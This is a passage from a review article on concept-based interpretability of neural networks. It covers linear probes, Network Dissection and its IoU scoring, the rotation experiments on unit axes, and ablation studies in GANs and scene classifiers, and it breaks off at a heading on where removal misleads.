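# Learning human-readable concepts from neural networks: methods and findings

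## What a concept inside a neural network is

Concept-based interpretability is a branch of machine learning research in which researchers search trained neural networks for variables that match ideas people already use, such as "stripes", "wheel" or "positive sentiment". A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with weights, often millions or billions of numbers, that a training algorithm adjusts little by little until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes the intermediate steps by hand, and ordinary training does nothing to make them intelligible, but some are intelligible anyway. Since the 2010s, researchers have studied which ones are and how to check, at first in image classifiers and later in language models and in networks for chess, proteins and sound.

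In this literature, a concept is a property that people can name or recognise from examples. The survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) quotes a definition that covers "any abstraction, such as a colour, an object, or even an idea". Because this definition is so broad, each method needs its own criterion for what counts as finding a concept inside the network, and these criteria differ.

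### Layers, units and activations

One image classifier can illustrate most of the definitions. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) studies Places-CNN, a convolutional neural network that sorts photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom, art gallery and bookstore. The network learned from 2.4 million labelled photographs, and its top prediction is correct for 50.0% of test images.

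A photograph enters the network as a grid of pixel values and passes through a series of layers, each made of units. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This output is the unit's activation. In a convolutional layer, a unit applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. It therefore produces a grid of activations, called its activation map, with high values wherever the pattern its weights detect occurs. Such a unit is also called a channel. The first layer of Places-CNN has 96 units with maps of 55 by 55 positions. The fifth has 256 units with maps of 13 by 13, which a pooling step shrinks to 6 by 6. Two more layers follow, each with 4,096 units that have no maps, and a final layer gives one score per kind of scene.

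The activations of a layer can be listed in a row to form a vector. After the fifth layer and its pooling step, this vector has 256 × 6 × 6 = 9,216 entries, so each photograph becomes one point in a 9,216-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. Most methods in this field are ways of finding structure in that space.

### Gradients and attribution maps

The gradient of a class score tells how fast the score would change if each input number changed slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to produce an early attribution map, a picture showing how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. Near a given image $I_0$, they approximated the score $S_c$ of class $c$ by a linear function:

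$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

One backward pass through the network gives $w$, which holds three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. The map shows the largest absolute value of the three at each pixel. Small changes to bright pixels would move the score most.

Pixel gradients tend to be noisy. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a popular successor, Grad-CAM, which uses the activation maps of a late convolutional layer instead. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every position in a unit's map and averages these gradients to get one weight per unit. It then multiplies each map by its weight, adds up the results, and sets negative values to zero. For the fifth layer of Places-CNN, this gives 256 weights and a coarse 13-by-13 heat map, which is stretched to cover the photograph.

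Both kinds of map show where the network responded, but not to what. A bright patch over the bed in a bedroom photograph could reflect the shape of the bed, the texture of the blanket or the colour of a pillow. Poeta and colleagues give this ambiguity as a main reason for explaining networks in terms of concepts. The same calculus can also be applied to the inner layers. If $h$ is a layer's activation vector, the slope of the score $S_c$ along any direction $v$ in activation space is $v \cdot \nabla_h S_c$. If $v$ represents a concept, this slope measures how sensitive the prediction is to that concept.

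### One unit, a direction or a region

The simplest place to look for a concept is a single unit, such as one in the fifth layer that activates strongly on lamps and weakly on everything else. A more general candidate is a direction, which is a weighted combination of the units in a layer. A single unit is the special case where that unit has weight one and all the others have weight zero. For this reason, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues took directions as the basic objects of study in *Zoom In* (2020), although they often found single units the most helpful to look at.

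A unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum, so it can measure an activation along a direction in one step. But a concept need not lie along a direction. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a network that tells tigers, zebras, lions and cows apart. Suppose the last layer before the output has two dimensions, with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can cut off any one corner of this square, so the output layer can separate all four animals. But no straight line can separate the striped animals from the others, even though the striped animals form two distinct clusters. A linear test for "striped" would need $w \cdot h + b > 0$ for both tigers and zebras, and adding these two conditions cancels $w$ and leaves $b > 0$. Lions and cows need the opposite sign, and adding their conditions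 gives $b < 0$, which is a contradiction.

Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept as a region of activation space. Given examples with and without stripes, they train a classifier that has a curved boundary and labels a new activation vector by how close it lies to the examples of each kind. The region can consist of several separate clusters. Because a region has no single direction, the slope formula above no longer applies, so they devised other measures of a concept's importance.

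### Units that respond to several things

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated concepts. In the standard example, Olah and colleagues described a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They concluded that no shared feature explained these responses, because images optimised by computer to activate the unit contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. Such units make a network hard to read. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections.

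Their explanation was superposition, the spreading of one concept over many units that mainly detect other things. One layer of InceptionV1 has a clean car detector, which combines windows above with wheels below. The next layer spreads "car" over several units that mostly detect dogs. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, so a network can represent more concepts than it has units. This causes little confusion as long as the concepts that share units, such as cars and dogs, seldom appear in the same picture.

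Cammarata, who co-wrote the article, no longer believes this. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread its classic evidence, and blamed the muddle in InceptionV1's late layers on flaws in the architecture and on weak tools. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now sees the cat-and-car unit as a detector of a V shape that cats and cars share. In the same report, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Measurements on language models are mixed. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that larger models need a smaller share of their units to keep their predictions nearly unchanged, but a larger number of them at each step. This result is about how many units matter at once and doesn't show what any of them means.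 The dispute over the V shape also reveals a weakness in the definition, because whether two things count as unrelated depends on which concepts the observer thought to try.

### Decodable, selective, used

"The network has the concept of a lamp" can mean at least three things, which papers easily conflate. The concept may be decodable, meaning that a simple classifier can predict from a layer's activations whether the photograph contains a lamp. A unit may be selective for the concept, with high activation on lamps and low activation otherwise. Or the network may use the concept, meaning that changing the part of the activations that carries "lamp" changes the output.

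A concept can be decodable from a layer, and even have a unit that responds selectively to it, without affecting the network's output. Suppose unit 1 responds to beds, unit 2 responds to lamps, and the bedroom score is $S = 3h_1 + 0h_2$. Lamps are perfectly decodable and unit 2 is perfectly selective for them, but setting $h_2$ to zero never changes the score because its weight is zero. A concept can also be decodable from a layer, and matter to later ones, without any unit devoted to it, as with the car spread over dog detectors.

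The usual tool for the first claim is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced as a kind of thermometer for layers. With $h_k$ the activations of layer $k$, the probe computes

$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b),$$

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. The network itself stays frozen, so the probe measures it without influencing it. Alain and Bengio probed for the network's own output classes and noted that any other labels would do. In ResNet-50, a much deeper image classifier, the error of the probes fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last.

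This improvement comes from deeper layers arranging information so that a weighted sum can extract it, since each layer contains only information that was already in the layer before it. An accurate probe does not show that training produced this arrangement. Alain and Bengio attached probes to an untrained network with random weights, using images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Passing the images through the random layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

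*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, therefore stresses comparisons with such randomised networks. A probe can also score well because it has learned the task itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same probe on shuffled labels that it can only memorise. If it still scores well, its accuracy on the real labels means little. Belinkov's deeper concern is that researchers train the network on one task and the probe on another, and nothing in the procedure connects the probe's success to the network's predictions.

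*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested whether a probe can find information that a network's task does not require. The networks classified pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. One set of networks was trained only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help with the task. A probe still predicted the tense of new sentences from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of the signal came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to about 63% for both networks, still above chance.

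A toy task shows more clearly that a probe can detect information a network doesn't need. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at a random place in half of the strings, which had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance. Networks with fewer units retained less of this information, so spare capacity may partly explain why networks keep it.

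Showing that the network uses a concept requires separate evidence. The most direct evidence comes from ablation, in which researchers set the unit or direction to zero, or to its average value, and check whether the output changes. Weights can also provide evidence. Olah and colleagues studied units in InceptionV1 that respond to curves. They showed this selectivity with natural photographs, artificial drawings and rotated copies of the same image. They then traced the outgoing weights to later units for circles and spirals, which showed how the rest of the network uses the curves.

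### Object detectors in a scene classifier

The clearest sign before 2017 that single units can match nameable things came from Places-CNN. Its training labels named only the scene, so it had no labels for objects such as beds or lamps. Zhou and colleagues first tested which objects the classification depended on. Using photographs with hand-drawn object outlines, they repeatedly removed the object whose removal lowered the correct scene's score least, until the network got the scene wrong. The bed remained in 87% of bedrooms, paintings in 81% of art galleries and the bookcase in 96% of bookstores.

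For each unit, the researchers picked the images that activated it most from a set of 200,000. To find the part of each image responsible, they covered it with a small patch at about 5,000 positions in turn and recorded how the activation changed. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then looked at the relevant parts of the unit's top 60 images and described the common theme in their own words. They also marked the images that did not fit and assigned the theme to one of six levels, from colours and lines up to whole scenes. Around 60% of the units in each layer met the threshold of 75% of images fitting the theme.

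Early layers had more units for colours and simple lines, while later layers had more for objects and scenes. After the fifth layer, the network had 15 units for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps, with each lamp unit preferring a different type of lamp. A network with the same architecture, trained to classify objects, had 15 units for dogs instead. The number of units for an object correlated much more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how common it was in scene photographs (0.54).

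This is good evidence of selectivity, and Zhou and colleagues supported it by checking the object units against thousands of fully annotated images. The evidence that the network uses these units is weaker. Deleting a bed from the picture shows that the bed matters to the network's answer, but the researchers did not switch off the bed units to test whether the effect depended on them. Also, 115 of the 256 units in that layer did not detect objects, which left open how much the network relied on textures or parts of objects.

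The amount of work was also a problem, since one worker would have to look at 15,360 images to label that single layer. Several of the same researchers automated the procedure. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) wrote that one reason for doing so was that human judgement could not keep up with networks the size of ResNet.

### Where the concepts come from

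Surveys divide the later methods in various ways. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023), for example, separates those that explain single units from those that explain whole layers. The most consequential choice, though, is who or what supplies the concepts. With a large labelled dataset, a computer can test every unit against a fixed vocabulary, but a unit that matches something outside that vocabulary scores badly even if it responds to nothing else. A user can instead provide examples of any concept, but the result then depends on what else those examples share. Concepts can also be introduced during training, as part of the network's design. Crabbé and van der Schaar object that when this relies on concept labels, somebody has to know which concepts matter before the network has learned the task. Unsupervised discovery needs no list because an algorithm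 groups the activations, but a person then has to decide whether each group is a concept and what to call it.

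## Network Dissection: matching single units to labelled concepts (2017)

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method for automatically labelling the units of a convolutional layer. It tests each unit on how well it outlines one kind of thing in photographs. A lamp detector, for example, should have high activations where there are lamps and low ones elsewhere. The method compares each unit's activation maps with the outlines of about 1,200 concepts and labels the unit with the concept that fits best. It only runs images through the network, so it needs no further training and no gradients.

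### The labelled images

The concepts come from Broden, short for "broadly and densely labelled dataset", which Bau and colleagues put together from five existing collections of annotated images and a set of colour names. It contains 1,197 classes in six categories:

| Category | Classes | Average images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
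| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The class counts in the table add up to 1,376, probably because some words serve as labels in more than one category.

Object, part and material labels mark exact pixels, while scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. A program gave every pixel one of eleven common colour names. The researchers merged synonyms, ignored positions such as "left" and "top", and dropped labels with fewer than ten images. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel labelled "left front cat leg" in one source collection is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden.

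### Scoring a unit

For a unit $k$, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run every Broden image $x$ through the network and record the unit's activation map $A_k(x)$.
2. Pool the unit's activations from all positions in all images, and find the threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% exceed, so that $P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the annotations by bilinear interpolation, which fills in values smoothly between neighbouring positions. Call the result $S_k(x)$.
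4. Mark every pixel where $S_k(x) \geq T_k$. These pixels form the unit's mask, $M_k(x)$.
5. For every concept $c$, compare the mask with $L_c(x)$, the pixels that carry the label $c$.

With maps of 13 by 13 positions, 60,000 images would give about 10 million activations per unit, and the threshold would keep about 50,000 of them. The comparison in the last step uses the intersection over union (IoU), a standard measure of how well two areas coincide:

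$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The numerator counts the pixels in both the mask and the concept, and the denominator counts those in at least one. A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0. The sums include only images with at least one label of the same category as $c$, because a texture detector can't be evaluated on a photograph that nobody labelled for textures. They pool pixels across images, so a photograph with a large lamp affects the score more than one with a small lamp.

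A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its score exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, only the highest-scoring one becomes the unit's label. To summarise a layer, Bau and colleagues count its unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts its units detect.

### What a score of 0.04 permits

Suppose a unit's mask covers 500 pixels across the dataset, the label "lamp" covers 800, and they share 120. The union is 500 + 800 − 120 = 1,180 pixels, so the score is 120/1,180, or about 0.10. The unit counts as a lamp detector, although 76% of its mask lies outside the lamp pixels and it misses 85% of them. With the same areas, it would still count if they shared only 51 pixels, and 90% of its mask would then lie outside the lamp pixels.

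Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, objected that the researchers never justified this cut-off and that even their best examples, such as a train detector in ResNet-152 with a score of 0.293, reach only about 0.30. Freiesleben also pointed out that only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit in ResNet, while 37 units match "airplane".

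The 0.04 threshold is stricter than it looks, however. A mask of 500 pixels out of 100,000 (0.5%), placed at random, would share only four pixels with the lamps on average, whereas the unit in the example shares thirty times as many. The fixed size of the mask also limits the score. If the mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 5%, the score cannot exceed 0.10, even when the whole mask lies on the concept. A score of 0.10 could therefore come from a unit that responds only to a large concept or from one that responds loosely to a small one.

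In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues reported that moving the cut-off changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. This result supports comparing networks, but it does not make the label on any one unit more reliable.

### How the threshold and the photographs shape the label

A label from Network Dissection describes only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. Zhou and colleagues tested thresholds from 0.25% to 4%. Stricter thresholds missed some objects, while looser ones gave more units general labels such as colours and textures. For example, two units that match paintings and horses respectively at 0.5% both match "brown" at looser thresholds. The researchers chose 0.5% because it brings out more specific concepts, but the unit also passes its weaker activations to the next layer.

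People also find those milder activations much harder to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed workers nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then asked them which of two further images activated it more. The workers were right about 80% of the time when those two images came from the extremes of the unit's range, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy dropped sharply when the images were less extreme.

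The choice of images can change a unit's label completely. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 units of a scene classifier twice, once with the ADE20k images from Broden and once with the Pascal images. For 60 of the units, the two labels were very different. Unit 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k (score 0.069) and "horse" with Pascal (0.171). Some pairs were closer, such as "plant" and "potted plant". If the units with very different labels were polysemantic, both concepts should pass the 0.04 cut-off, but the concept from the other collection usually scored below it. The researchers recommend using labelled images that resemble the network's training data.

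### Whether people agree with the labels

Bau and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to check the labels. The network was AlexNet, an early convolutional image classifier, trained on the same scene photographs as Places-CNN. For each unit, a rater saw 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted and answered yes or no to whether a given word or short phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from the people who had described units by hand for the 2014 study, but raters did not know the source of each phrase.

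| Convolutional layer | Units people could describe | Approval of human labels | Approval of automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels did worst in the first layer, where Broden's colours and textures fit only a minority of the units. At conv5, raters approved 75% of the automatic labels for object units, compared with 90% of the human labels. For texture units, they approved only 39% of the automatic labels, compared with 96% of the human ones. For scene units, they approved slightly more of the automatic labels (86%) than of the human ones (81%). Some mismatches were reasonable alternative readings of the same images. For example, people described one conv4 unit as detecting windows, while the algorithm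 chose the texture "chequered".

The comparison favours the human labels somewhat, because the percentages cover only units for which raters had already accepted a human description. The test also cannot reveal that a label is too broad, because it uses only a unit's top images, a limitation that Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) demonstrated in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. In their example, a unit activates on dogs and cats but not on bears, monkeys or flamingos. All of its top images show animals, so "animal" would be rated as highly as the correct label, "pet". The IoU is lower for "animal", because that label also covers images on which the unit stays inactive. With six animal images, three of them of pets, "pet" scores 1 and "animal" scores 0.5.

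Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring a label. They doubled a concept's labels by adding false positives at random, then checked whether its score fell. The score based on top images never fell, while the IoU fell for more than 99% of units. When they instead deleted half of a concept's correct labels, the IoU fell for 94% of units. The IoU was one of only five measures to pass both tests.

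Oikarinen and colleagues compared measures on units whose correct label they knew, such as those in a classifier's output layer. The correlation between activations and labels separated right labels from wrong ones more reliably than the IoU did, scoring 0.88 against 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They think the IoU does worse because it reduces each activation to "on" or "off", and no single threshold suits every unit.

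### Are units better than random directions?

Labelling single units makes sense only if units are special in some way. An influential earlier paper argued that they are not. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared the images that most activated a single unit with those that most activated a random direction $v$ in the same layer:

$$x' = \arg\max_{x} \, \langle \phi(x), v \rangle$$

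Here $\phi(x)$ is the layer's activation vector for image $x$, and the angle brackets denote the dot product, which measures how far $\phi(x)$ extends along $v$. When $v$ is a single unit, the formula gives that unit's top images. In a network for handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a rounded stroke at the bottom, and those for a random direction shared a loop at the lower left. Results for AlexNet on ordinary photographs looked similar. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning belongs to the activation space as a whole rather than to individual units. They judged this by eye, from a short row of top images per direction.

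Bau and colleagues used their score to test the claim. If meaningful concepts appear in most directions, replacing the units with a random set of perpendicular directions should change which concepts turn up but not how many. For the 256 units of AlexNet's conv5, they drew a random rotation $Q$, a 256-by-256 matrix that turns the activation space without stretching it. They then ran Network Dissection on $Qf(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the layer's activations, treating each of the 256 entries as a unit, and found 80% fewer unique detectors than in $f(x)$. They also rotated the axes in steps, using fractional powers $Q^\alpha$ with $\alpha$ rising from 0 to 1, and the number of detectors fell as the rotation grew. They repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects. The number of detectors fell in both, and fell more in the scene network, which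 had more detectors before rotation.

The rotated activations also show how Szegedy and colleagues could have reached the opposite view, since a few top images can make a direction look more selective than it is. The rotated direction that best matches "head" has top images that look highly consistent, but it scores lower over the whole dataset than the best single unit.

Rotation destroys no information. If the rest of the network computes $g(f(x))$, a modified version that first undoes the rotation gives the same output:

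$$g'(r) = g(Q^\top r), \qquad g'(Qf(x)) = g(Q^\top Q f(x)) = g(f(x))$$

Zhou and colleagues confirmed that ordinary training works almost as well on rotated activations. They froze AlexNet up to the pooling step after conv5, reset the three layers above it to random weights, and retrained those layers to classify 365 kinds of scene. The original network was 50.3% accurate. After retraining, accuracy was 51.9% with unrotated activations and 51.7% with rotated ones.

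The fall in detectors shows that, in this layer, Broden's concepts match single units much more often than random directions. But random directions are a weak baseline because each one blends all 256 units, with a typical weight of 1/16 on each. A carefully chosen direction, such as a concept activation vector learned from examples of the concept, might still match a concept better than any unit does.

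The retraining result shows that a network can be just as accurate without concept-aligned units, so accuracy doesn't measure interpretability. It doesn't show that the original network would be as accurate without its lamp units, because the rotated activation vectors still contain those units' information in mixed form.

### Why the axes might matter

In a purely linear network, there would be no reason to expect anything special about units. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) explains this with two layers of weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$. Rotating the first layer's output by any rotation $O$ changes nothing if the second layer undoes it:

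$$W_2 O^{-1} O W_1 x = W_2 W_1 x$$

Each unit could then represent anything at all without changing the network's output.

Most of the networks in these experiments are different because they apply ReLU, a rule that sets negative values to zero, to each unit separately. The result therefore depends on which axes ReLU acts on. For example, ReLU turns the activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating them by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls such axes a privileged basis, meaning that the network's design encourages concepts to line up with the units, but notes that they often fail to do so.

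Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, proved that the only invertible linear changes that have the same effect before or after ReLU are those that reorder the units and multiply them by positive numbers. They also repeated the rotation experiment on three networks trained to recognise objects. In a standard ResNet-50, rotation reduced the share of units with a label, as it had in AlexNet. In a ResNet-50 without the ReLU at the output of each block of layers, the share stayed level. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks an activation function at that point, the share went up. These last two networks had far fewer labelled units before rotation. The 2017 result therefore holds for layers with ReLU, but not for convolutional networks in general.

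The effect of a rotation also depends on where in the network it happens. Zhou and colleagues rotated AlexNet's activations after ReLU, so the next layer could absorb the rotation into its weights. Godfrey and colleagues rotated the values before ReLU in a small network, then froze the early layers and retrained the later ones. Their rotation reduced accuracy considerably more than reordering and rescaling the units did. So the near tie between 51.9% and 51.7% doesn't mean that the choice of axes is irrelevant to the computation.

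If training favours certain axes, separately trained networks should end up with similar ones. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) calls this the convergent basis hypothesis, in contrast to the view that networks learn similar spaces with arbitrarily rotated axes. Godfrey and colleagues found partial support for it. They fed the output of one network's early layers into the later layers of another, through a connection that could only reorder and rescale units. At all but one layer, accuracy stayed within 10 percentage points of the original networks. A connection that could apply any linear map lost almost no accuracy, so the two sets of units were related but did not correspond one to one.

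*Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers one theoretical reason for such agreement. It argues that if two networks solve a sufficiently hard task with sufficiently few resources, and their neighbouring layers match up to a linear map, then their single units must match as well. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) describes language models as having a real preference for particular axes, but a weaker one than convolutional networks have, which suggests that the preference is stronger in vision than in language.

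### Which networks have more detectors

Bau and colleagues also compared networks by their number of unique detectors. In the journal version, which added DenseNet, ResNet had the most in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, so deeper designs tended to have more. Training on scenes led to more detectors than training on ImageNet, a collection of object photographs, perhaps because recognising a scene involves several objects.

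This ranking partly reflects size. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-152 has 2,048 units, eight times as many as AlexNet's, and so has more chances to match a concept. VGG ranks first in unique detectors per unit. In their human test, Zimmermann and colleagues found that none of nine models, including a ResNet, a DenseNet and a ConvNeXt, had units that were easier to interpret than GoogLeNet's. The two findings are compatible, since a layer can cover more concepts without its average unit becoming easier to interpret.

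Among the AlexNet units that people could describe, most in the first layer detected colours (36 of 57), while most in the fifth detected objects (114 of 194) and only 12 detected colours.

The training task strongly affected which concepts the units detected. Zhou and colleagues examined twelve networks trained on self-supervised tasks, which need no human labels. The tasks included solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, predicting the sounds that go with a video frame, and adding colour to grey images. These networks had many texture detectors and few object detectors. The colouring network had almost no colour detectors, perhaps because its input images were all grey. The researchers suggest that units come to represent what the task requires. A network trained to write captions developed many object detectors, so captions can apparently take the place of class labels.

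For the training settings, the researchers started from an AlexNet trained on 205 kinds of scene and changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Accuracy | Effect on detectors |
|---|---|---|
| New random starting weights (three runs) | about 50.0% | Similar numbers |
| No dropout | 49.2% | More for textures, fewer for objects |
| Batch normalisation | 50.5% | Far fewer |

During training, dropout switches off random units so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them, and batch normalisation keeps each unit's activations on a common scale. The researchers guessed that batch normalisation makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes as it learns, but they did not test this. Their guess can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet and DenseNet use batch normalisation throughout and still have the most unique detectors.

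Widening a layer increased the number of concepts it detected, up to a point. Zhou and colleagues replaced AlexNet's final layers with a simpler output stage and widened conv5 from 256 to 768 units. The number of unique detectors rose considerably, while accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts. Either this design cannot separate more concepts, or separating more would not help it classify scenes.

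### How labels change during training

Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each. Some units changed their label during training. Two detected roads at first and later became detectors for cars and for airplanes.

Retraining a network on a new task also changed some units' labels. After an AlexNet trained on objects was retrained on scenes, 139 of its 256 conv5 units kept their concept. Of the other 117, all but eight switched to a concept with some visual similarity to the old one, most often in shape (47 units) or texture (31). One unit that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector. This suggests that a label such as "dog" can miss much of what a unit responds to, since the unit could come to detect waterfalls while still responding to white patches.

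### From labels to explanations

Zhou and colleagues also used the labels to explain predictions. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of a ResNet, so the score for a class was a sum, $s = \sum_n w_n x_n$, where $x_n$ is the total activation of unit $n$ and $w_n$ is its weight. The units with the largest terms $w_n x_n$ contributed most to the score. For a photograph correctly classified as "gardening", these were units for people, arms, plates and potted plants. Another gardening photograph was misclassified as "cutting vegetables", partly because a table unit responded to the ground. These terms account exactly for the linear classifier's score, but not for the ResNet's own output.

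The researchers acknowledge several limits. The method cannot identify what a unit detects if Broden has no label for it, as with the corner of a room. A unit that detects something narrower than Broden's labels, such as the leg of a wooden stool, may score too low on "chair" to count as a detector. The method also cannot find a concept that several units represent together. An enlarged activation map can be a few pixels out of place, which lowers the score. Counting unique detectors may favour large networks.

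The scoring also leaves out the network's output, so a match shows that a unit is selective for a concept, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), by several of the same researchers, examines this question by manipulating units directly.

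## Removing, combining and describing units (2018 to 2026)

A unit can match a concept even if the network doesn't use that unit. To find out which units a network uses, researchers began removing units (setting them to zero) and checking how the output changed.

### Switching off units in an image generator

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) ran this test on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. A generator's units activate before the picture exists, so a unit whose activation map matches the trees can't be detecting them. It either helps produce them or is merely active alongside other units that do.

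The researchers first matched units to concepts by overlap, much as in Network Dissection. Nobody had annotated the generated pictures, so a segmentation network, which outlines objects automatically, replaced the hand-drawn outlines. They then intervened on sets of units. Let $U$ be a set of units in one layer, $r$ the activations of all the other units, and $f$ the layers that follow. Switching $U$ off gives the picture $x_a = f(0, r)$, and forcing it on gives $x_i = f(k, r)$, where $k$ is a fixed high value for the concept. The average causal effect of $U$ on concept $c$ is

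$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)],$$

where $s_c$ marks whether the segmentation network finds $c$ at a location, and the averages run over pictures and locations.

A layer of 512 units has more than $10^{35}$ possible sets of 20, too many to try. Bau and colleagues instead gave each unit a strength between 0 and 1 and used gradient descent to find the strengths with the largest effect, adding a penalty to keep the strengths small. They then chose the units with the highest strengths as the set.

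In a generator of conference room images, switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which units were chosen. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely disappeared. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when nearly every training picture contains it.

Forcing units on showed how much their effect depends on the surroundings. Turning on twenty door units could add a door to a building, especially where there was already a window, in a size and style that suited the building. The same units at the same strength produced no door in the sky or on a tree, so later layers can cancel the effect of earlier ones.

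The researchers also found 20 units that produced visible flaws. Removing them lowered the Fréchet inception distance from 43.16 to 27.14. This distance measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real photographs. Removing 20 random units left it at 43.17, so the improvement depended on which units they removed.

### Which scenes a classifier loses

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* repeated the generator experiment with trees. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees cut the number of tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures of churches. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

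The same researchers then turned to VGG-16, a classifier trained on 365 kinds of scene. They set each of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer to zero in turn, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still tell each kind of scene from all the others. For ski resorts, the four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers ranked units on training images and measured the effect of removing them on separate images:

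| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance: 50%) | All 365 kinds of scene (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other scenes showed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced accuracy on it to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

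These results bear on a dispute over whether selective units matter. Morcos and colleagues (2018) found that removing units selective for a single class hurt overall accuracy no more than removing other units. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) set out to re-examine that result. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, also concluded that interpretable units were not critical to how well a network generalises. But overall accuracy is a poor measure of the importance of a unit that serves only a few classes. With 365 equally common classes, misclassifying every example of one class can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 percentage points. Selectivity for a class is also different from matching a concept. In VGG-16, the units that best matched concepts were important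 to many classes, as one would expect of a unit that detects trees.

### Where removal misleads

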